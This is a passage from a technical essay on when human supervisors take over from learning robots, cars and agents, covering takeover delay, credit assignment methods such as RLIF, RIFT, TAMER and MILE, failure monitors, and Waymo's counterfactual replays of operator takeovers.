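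The targets also made some of the delay deliberate, so the recordings may differ from those of an inattentive supervisor. LfDI ignores any error further back than its window, and its only tests were in simulation. Someone supervising a robot all day might be less willing to grade every takeover.

### A late stop without a correction

Pronovost and colleagues tested delay in a setting where the agent had no corrections to copy. A program stopped the agent a fixed number of steps after the agent met the program's criterion for a takeover. The table shows how often agents trained with each method succeeded without supervision.

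| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF's margins of error are about 0.2 for delays up to 20 steps, so the rise between 8 and 12 steps is probably noise. The collapse at 32 steps is far too large to be chance.

The discount alone can't explain this collapse. With the discount of 0.99 used in the lunar lander tests, a penalty still has 72% of its strength 32 steps earlier. But the agent takes many other actions in those 32 steps and has to learn which of them mattered. The test's rules may have made this harder. If an attempt ended during the delay, the program stepped in at the final step, so even an action that completed the task could get the penalty.

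RIFT also gets information about those actions from a starting policy, because it penalizes the agent for departing from that policy. If the starting policy usually chooses a harmless action, the penalty for departing favors keeping that action despite an occasional misplaced penalty. The delay results don't include the starting policy's success rate, so they don't show how much of the 99% came from the takeovers.

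These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that late takeovers are worse to learn from. HG-DAgger learns less well from them because it copies corrections that begin in the wrong place, whereas RIFT copies no corrections. Both successful methods rely on a source of good actions, which is expert driving for LfDI and the starting policy for RIFT. LfDI failed on the highway without the noise loss, and RIFT loses its advantage over RLIF without a useful starting policy.

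RIFT's delay test was also easier in one respect, because the delay was constant and so the takeover usually came at the same interval after the behaviour that prompted it. Human delays vary, and Pronovost and colleagues used no human supervisors, so their results don't show that RIFT would handle this variation.

### The agent may recover by itself

Waiting also gives the agent a chance to recover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, an experienced participant gave the robot time to explore and stepped in only because it was navigating inefficiently. Another followed a timing rule before helping.

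Software agents provide some evidence that needless interventions do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs of language-model agents on the same tasks with and without interventions. The interventions rescued seven runs that would have failed but spoiled 11 that would have succeeded, some of them within one step. When interventions were held back for a minimum number of steps, the success rate recovered by two to three percentage points. The counts are small, but they show how early interventions can hurt an agent that usually succeeds.

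A cleaner comparison would start both runs from the moment of the decision. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses this design. An agent runs for a set delay, then the researchers split the run into two copies and apply a recovery procedure to only one. The average benefit of intervening is the share of all tasks in which it turns a failure into a success, minus the share in which it turns a success into a failure. Repeating the test with different delays would show when waiting stops being worthwhile.

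*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robot arms 128,340 times from saved moments in their attempts. One robot policy failed in 66 of 481 attempts. Only 14 of these failures contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. The count rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and drew back its arm. These estimates are cautious, so the true numbers may be higher.

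In many of these failures, waiting to take over left little chance of recovery. One attempt could not be recovered after step 48, but the robot kept failing until the time limit at step 220. A supervisor who waited for clear proof of failure would have taken over too late to help.

Needless stops wasted a lot of time because most attempts succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping an attempt and starting a new one. Stopping a doomed attempt saves the rest of its time, but stopping a good one requires a reset and another full attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the good attempts. A simple monitor that stopped the robot when its hand had hardly moved for a while did worse than never stopping.

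The calculation counts a failure only as lost time. If a failed attempt breaks something or injures someone, a much higher rate of needless stops is acceptable. A takeover also differs from a reset because the person may finish the task from where the robot left off.

#### Once a deviation has become stable

A robot that has been in trouble for a while often can't recover. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of situations in which a robot has already gone off course. Three annotators reviewed each attempt and discarded deviations that the robot had corrected itself. On one of the two simulation platforms, policies recovered from situations drawn from their own failures in 15% to 20% of trials. For each policy's set of situations, the best alternative policy recovered in 58% to 70% of trials.

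The low rates come from deviations that had already led to failure, so they don't apply to every small deviation. But they suggest that a supervisor gains little by waiting for the same policy to recover from a lasting problem, even when the situation is far from hopeless.

Li and colleagues also restarted the same policy 30 steps before the point they had marked, which raised its success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. The rate was 77.0% when the policy ran until a trained monitor detected trouble and then went back 30 steps. Letting the robot try first may therefore be best, but only if someone can undo the consequences.

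#### Waiting for a lasting lack of progress

An automatic system can use a similar rule. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a real robot arm with a program that can take over before a human needs to. They point out that the value of a state often dips briefly while the robot makes contact, lines up an object or adjusts its grip. Their program therefore tracks the trend over the last K steps:

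risk = (1 − Vₜ) × the sum over i from 0 to K − 1 of γⁱ × (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

Vₜ is the estimated value, ΔV is its change in one step, and ε is the expected progress per step. The factor γ gives less weight to older steps, and 1 − Vₜ reduces the risk near completion.

Suppose that in the example drive the value rises by 0.02 per step until it reaches 0.72 at step 8, then falls by 0.05 per step. With ε = 0.02, K = 3 and γ = 0.9, the risk is about 0.02 at step 9, 0.05 at step 10 and 0.11 at step 14. With a low threshold, the program would take over at about the same time as B, and with a high one it would wait as long as C.

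Across five tasks, the arm succeeded in 88% of test attempts, compared with 81% when people made all the interventions. With only 20 attempts per task, chance could explain this difference. The drop in human control was much clearer, from 34.3% of training steps to 14.6%. But Deng and colleagues replaced many human corrections with automatic ones, so later takeovers don't account for the whole drop.

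### Less work for the supervisor

A patient supervisor makes fewer takeovers if the agent often recovers. When the agent doesn't recover, a late rescue may take longer than an early correction would have. Whether waiting reduces the supervisor's work therefore depends on the agent, and total time under human control measures that work better than the number of takeovers.

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, measured this time for two robot arms handling objects such as towels, boxes and pegs. Their system compares the robot's planned movements with recordings of successful attempts. If the camera images or the planned movements look too different in two consecutive checks, an operator takes over. The policy keeps planning in the background, and the system returns control to it once two consecutive plans look acceptable.

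After two rounds of training on seven tasks, policies trained with automatic switching succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 68.6% when the operator decided when to switch. Automatic switching also reduced the average time the operator controlled the robot from 179.9 to 122.9 seconds per task. But manual switching gave slightly higher success on two tasks and used less operator time on another.

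Tang and Zhi attribute the improvement to when the takeover ends. An operator who has to press a button often keeps control after the robot has recovered, which fills the recordings with driving that the policy could already do. This is plausible, but the system also chose when each takeover began, and the researchers didn't test the two decisions separately. The results support automatic switching but don't show that a later takeover is better. They also exclude the time an operator spends waiting to take over.

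### Late takeovers contain recoveries

Late takeovers can also teach an agent how to recover from errors. A policy can do this poorly even if it does well from a normal start. In *RoboRecover*, one policy completed 98.8% of attempts from the usual starting positions but only 48.0% from situations where a robot had gone off course.

Li and colleagues showed that examples of recovery can help. They selected situations that their main policy handled badly, collected successful recoveries by other policies, and trained a separate controller on those recoveries. Letting this controller act for 30 steps before returning control raised the success rate from 64.4% to 71.2%. Going back 30 steps produced a larger gain, but a real robot can use this method without undoing anything.

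People could stage failures to collect examples of recovery. According to *RaC* (2025), a paper on collecting recovery data for robots, staged failures may not resemble the errors a trained policy makes. A late takeover avoids this problem because it begins in a situation the policy reached by itself.

Unplanned takeovers may not contain a useful mix of behaviour, though. *RaC* reports that without a standard procedure, operators rarely balance recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar situation, well with correction, which shows it how to continue the task. It therefore requires operators to recover first and then correct.

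This rule can help an agent learn to avoid an error as well as recover from it. If a robot knocks an object while trying to grasp it, the operator can move the gripper back above the object and then demonstrate a proper grasp. The recording shows both how to recover and what the robot should have done when it made the error. C can't do this on the road, because steering back into the lane leaves the car past the place where it went wrong. To teach the correct steering at step 8, someone has to demonstrate that stretch on another drive.

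## Can an early takeover be told from a late one?

A learning system could assign blame more accurately given the takeover delay, but it often can't infer the delay from the recording. Suppose supervisor A takes over at step 7 on every drive. A might be preventing a crash each time, because the car would otherwise make a steering error at step 8, or interrupting a good drive each time, because the car would never make that error. The recordings are the same in both cases, since the car drives through steps 1 to 6 and A drives from step 7.

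Collecting more of these recordings doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. A recording is evidence for one explanation over the other only if it is more probable under that explanation, and here each recording is as probable under one as under the other.

If A takes over on only some drives, the others give limited information about how often the car would make the steering error without A. Suppose A takes over on 50 of 100 drives, and the car makes the error on five of the other 50. Without A, the car would have made the error on between five and 55 of the 100 drives. The recordings don't show how A chose when to take over. If A chose the 50 drives at random, the best estimate is ten. If A can sense when the car is about to make an error, the number is higher.

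Reactive takeovers are easier to study because the error is in the recording, but nothing marks it as the error. In supervisor B's recording, the steering jerks at step 8 and B takes over at step 10. B may have been reacting to the jerk, or may have thought it harmless and taken over out of worry about the next bend. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs an assumption about how people behave or evidence from outside the recording.

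### Assuming a typical delay

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, faced a similar problem with simpler signals. In their TAMER framework, a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action for which it expects the most approval. In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so people could judge each move separately. A simulated car chose an action every 150 milliseconds, which was too fast for anyone to judge a single action.

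Knox and Stone therefore treat the person's delay as random. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, the credit for a past step is

∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

Each past step's credit is the probability that the person was responding to that step, and the credits of all past steps add up to 1. The density is zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond faster.

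One of their densities is a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds and then falls quickly. The table compares it with a uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds for takeovers in the example drive, using half-second steps. Any credit not shown goes to the drift after the error.

| Takeover | Gamma: steering error | Gamma: harmless steps | Uniform: steering error | Uniform: harmless steps |
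|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B, step 10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| C, step 14 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The gamma density works fairly well for B but gives almost no credit to the error in C's recording. The uniform density gives the error some credit in both recordings, but in B's it gives six times as much to harmless driving. Both densities fail for A, who expected the error before it happened. The credits cover only past steps and have to add up to 1, so no choice of density would leave any for that error.

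*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) found that the choice of density matters. People trained an agent to play a bowling video game, nine of them with a uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds and eight with the gamma density. The agents trained with the uniform density scored higher. The researchers think this is because people tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The uniform density puts more than half its weight in that range, compared with less than 1% for the gamma density. The groups were small and the researchers tested only one game, but the explanation is convincing.

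Even with the better density, a single signal didn't identify the action that mattered. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each signal applied to roughly 75 steps, and training pushed the agent's prediction for all of them towards the same value. The agent could identify the important actions only because it received many signals, typically about 1,000 in a 15-minute session. A supervisor who takes over a few times an hour provides far fewer.

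Researchers have kept using the early densities. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, a 2024 study of spoken feedback, used the same gamma distribution. In their review of the field, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe the best choice of density as unclear and largely unexplored. A density for key presses may also be wrong for takeovers, since grabbing a steering wheel takes longer than pressing a key already under a finger.

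A team could measure its supervisors' delays by planting errors at known steps in a simulator and timing the takeovers. This would measure only reactive takeovers, because nobody can foresee an error inserted at random.

### Combining the delay with the driving

The car's behaviour can provide evidence as well as the timing. Suppose B takes over at step 10, and earlier measurements show that B's delay is 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the jerk in the steering makes an error at step 8 five times as likely as the recording would otherwise suggest. Multiplying the delay probability for step 8 by five and then dividing every weight by the total gives the probability that the error happened at each step:

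| When the error happened | Probability from the delay | Weight with the jerk | Result if an error must have happened | Result if there may have been none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Step 8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Step 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Step 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Not yet | – | – | – | 0.14 |

The last column allows for an anticipatory takeover, with an assumed prior probability of 0.3 that no error had happened yet. The four weights add up to 2.6, and multiplying them by the remaining 0.7 gives 1.82. The probability of an anticipatory takeover is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.82), or 0.14, and the probability of an error at step 8 is 0.7 × 2.0 / 2.12, or 0.66.

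A system could divide a takeover penalty of -1 by giving -0.66 to step 8 and a total of -0.20 to the steps around it. It would withhold the remaining -0.14 in case the car had done nothing wrong. Unlike TAMER's credits, these penalties don't have to add up to the whole signal.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.3 chance that no error had happened yet. If that chance were 0.6, the probability of an anticipatory takeover would be 0.37, and step 8 would get only 0.49. The assumption matters even more for A's takeover at step 7, because with no jerk in the recording, the probability of an anticipatory takeover stays at whatever the researcher assumed. If smooth driving is a fifth as likely after an error as without one, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.68, but the researcher needs evidence for that ratio too.

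The delay probabilities can also rule out the step that prompted the takeover. If the maximum delay is four steps, the model can't attribute C's takeover at step 14 to anything before step 10. Step 8 gets a probability of zero however violently the steering jerked, so the model should leave a small probability for much longer delays.

### Modelling what the supervisor expected

In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık model the supervisor's expectations instead of the delay. A person who takes over has compared their own action with the one they expect from the robot. The probability that they take over in state s, if they would choose action a themselves, is

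Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a′ is the robot's expected action, E averages over the person's beliefs about that action, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose correct steering is worth 3 more than the steering error on this scale, and c is 2. A supervisor who thinks the car will make the error with probability 0.8 expects to gain 2.4 by taking over, so the probability of a takeover is Φ(0.4), or 0.66. If the supervisor thinks the probability of the error is only 0.1, the expected gain is 0.3 and the probability of a takeover is Φ(−1.7), or 0.04.

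The system is not given the values or the person's beliefs. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, in proportion to e to the power of Q, so it can replace the difference in value with a difference in log probability. For example, if a person would be nine times as likely to steer back as to carry on, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. One neural network learns how the person would act, and a second learns what the person expects the robot to do. After training, the robot uses only the first network, as its policy.

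This model can account for foresight, which TAMER's densities can't. If A takes over for fear of what the car will do next, the model can treat the takeover as evidence about the coming action, without blaming the driving at steps 5 and 6. But the model covers only one action ahead. If A takes over at step 7 because A expects an error at step 8, the model can attribute the takeover only to fear of the action at step 7.

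It also can't separate strong fear from low effort. A takeover probability of 0.66 fits a supervisor who gives the error a probability of 0.8 when c is 2, or one who is certain of the error when c is 2.6. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task. Even a perfect model of A's beliefs would show only what A expected, and A could be wrong about the car. The paper assumes that people predict the robot accurately, and lists this as a limitation.

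In a study with ten participants, a robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The participants were in control about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network without the model's structure or a baseline that always predicted the person would not step in. In a separate test with one person, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts after four rounds of three attempts each. The simulated tests are weaker evidence because the simulated supervisors followed the same model that the method assumes.

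None of these tests measured when the robot's errors began, so they don't show whether MILE can tell early takeovers from late ones. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE ignores deliberate waiting, such as letting a robot fail when it can recover. The people in *Q-OIL* tended to step in after progress had stalled, which is closer to deliberate waiting than to how MILE models a supervisor. MILE may therefore suit a driver who takes over before a difficult turn better than someone watching a robot fumble with an object.

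### Asking the supervisor

A supervisor usually knows more about a takeover than any model can infer. The most direct way to learn what they know is to play back the recording and ask them to mark where things began to go wrong. They can move backwards and forwards through the recording, which they couldn't do during the drive. If things went wrong gradually, a range of steps, as in FailPoint-X, is a better answer than a single step.

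The wording of the question matters. After an anticipatory takeover, A might answer "nothing" to "What had gone wrong?" but "it was going to leave the road" to "What did you expect to happen?" A form with space only for the step where the error began pushes A to name one, and A may choose the drive along the lane edge.

Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who knows that a takeover came at step 10 will look for a fault just before it and may mistake a normal movement of the wheel for one. To test for this, researchers could cut recordings off at random points, include drives that had no takeover, and show them to a second person who doesn't know which are which. If that person marks errors equally often in both kinds of drive, the marks contain little information.

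Zhu and colleagues train LfDI with four coarse grades of lateness. They assume that people generally know afterwards how late they took over, so the supervisor can grade the takeovers once all the driving is finished, without interrupting the supervision. They expect finer grades to help the learning system but to cause more mistakes and more work for the supervisor. Inaccurate grades made LfDI's results worse, but they don't report how accurate their supervisors' grades were.

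The accuracy determines how much B's report should change the estimate. B's takeover had a 0.14 probability of being anticipatory. Suppose B says that nothing had gone wrong yet. If people say this after 80% of anticipatory takeovers and 10% of reactive ones, the probability rises to 0.57. If the 80% stays the same but people also say it after 40% of reactive takeovers, perhaps because they don't like to admit being slow, the probability rises only to 0.25.

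Researchers could measure these percentages by planting errors in a simulator and asking supervisors about the takeovers that follow. For anticipatory takeovers, they could compare people's answers with what the car does when nobody takes over. Even a sincere answer from A shows only what A feared, because A never saw what the car would have done without the takeover.

### Replaying the drive without the takeover

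A simulation can fill in the missing part of the recording by letting the car carry on. Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, does this after its trained operators take control. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

1. Place the simulated car where the real one was just before the takeover, with the same speed, direction and acceleration.
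2. Run the driving software on the recorded sensor data and simulate the next few seconds.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
4. If it does, replace their recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid collisions, and check again for contact.

The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with an operator around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one. It reports 18 real contacts with other vehicles or people, and 29 that happened only in simulation. In those 29 cases, the operator's takeover probably prevented a contact.

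More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but this doesn't mean that those takeovers were mistakes. The paper counts every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those were related to safety. A car can also drive badly without touching anything, so Waymo also looks for near misses.

The software version matters when assigning blame. Schwall and colleagues used the version that was driving at the time, because later versions already reflected lessons from these takeovers. If a newer version drives safely through step 8, Waymo may simply have fixed the error, and A could still have been right to step in.

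#### When other people's reactions are wrong

The recorded road users responded to the operator's driving, not to what the software would have done. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing and the recorded driver behind doesn't brake, the simulation shows a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The fourth step of the procedure corrects this mistake.

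The procedure guards less well against the opposite mistake. Suppose an operator brakes hard, and a cyclist notices and moves aside. In the replay, the software doesn't brake, but the recorded cyclist still moves aside. Because the vehicle and the cyclist never overlap, the procedure doesn't model what the cyclist would have done if the operator hadn't braked. The takeover then looks unnecessary even though it may have prevented a collision.

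When Waymo does model other people, its published results assume one fixed response to each situation. Real drivers vary, and a small difference in response time can decide whether two cars collide. Suppose the driver behind must brake within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision, and 80% of drivers would do so. A model with a fixed response time of one second predicts no collision, but the real chance of one is 20%. Schwall and colleagues note that simulating a range of responses is possible but more complex, and they call their replays informative but not definitive.

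These errors grow with the length of the replay, so early takeovers are the hardest to check. If each step lasts half a second, the crash at step 17 comes 1.5 seconds after C's takeover, 3.5 seconds after B's and five seconds after A's. Over five seconds, other drivers have more time to react to each other, and the simulated car may reach places from which the real sensors never recorded the road.

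#### Finding the error by restarting

A single replay from the moment of takeover suggests whether the takeover was needed, but not when the error began. To locate the error, a team can restart the simulation from earlier points and look for the largest drop in the success rate from one point to the next, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents. In the example drive, 90% of replays from state 8 would end safely and none from state 9 would, so the error came at step 8, before B took over.

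For A, replays show that the car makes the error on about 10% of drives from state 7, but not whether it would have made the error on this drive. That probability is enough for training, because the learning system needs an estimate of how risky the situation was. Estimating it takes many replays, since there is a 12% chance that 20 in a row would show no error.

Simulated robots are well suited to this method. The simulator can save the exact situation at each step, and many tasks involve no other people whose reactions would have to be predicted. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated robot arms this way to find out which attempts the robot could still complete. A team with human supervisors could save the situation at every takeover, let the person continue, and run the replays overnight. The results would still depend on how well the simulator reproduces effects like friction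 and slipping.

Replaying even a sample of takeovers would help with the rest. The share of replayed takeovers in which the car had not yet made an error could replace the assumed 0.3 in the earlier calculation. The replays could also show how often a jerk in the steering marks an error, as long as the sample includes both calm and alarming takeovers.

### Checking the trained agent

A team that can't recover the timing of takeovers can still find out whether it matters for its agent, first by testing the same version with and without a supervisor on similar drives. If supervisor A takes over on all of 100 drives, and the car crashes on ten of another 100 when it drives alone, about 90 of A's takeovers were unnecessary, although nobody can say which. If B takes over on only ten of 100 drives and the crash rate is the same, most of B's takeovers were probably needed. For a car meant for public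 roads, the unsupervised drives would have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

Small improvements are hard to detect this way. A team needs about 430 drives with each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of telling a crash rate of 10% from one of 5% at the usual level of statistical significance. Tests that start in chosen situations are more efficient. Starting the car in state 9 shows whether it can recover from the drift, and sending it down a narrow road shows whether it has learned to avoid lane edges.

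The second check is to repeat the training with different timing. The easiest way is to keep the recordings and move only the blame, for example by putting B's takeover penalty on step 7 or 8 instead of step 9. If the resulting agents drive equally well, mistakes in the assumed delay do little harm on this task. If moving the penalty earlier makes the car avoid lane edges, the data may contain anticipatory takeovers.

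Changing which states and actions the system blames doesn't change when the corrections were demonstrated, so testing the effect of late corrections requires changing when the takeovers happen. A program can act as the supervisor and take over later, as in Zhu and colleagues' Humanoid test. In a simulator that can return to earlier states, the program can also let the simulation run until an error appears, then go back a few steps and take over before it happens. Training should be repeated several times at each setting, because results from runs of the same method can differ by as much as the effect of the timing.
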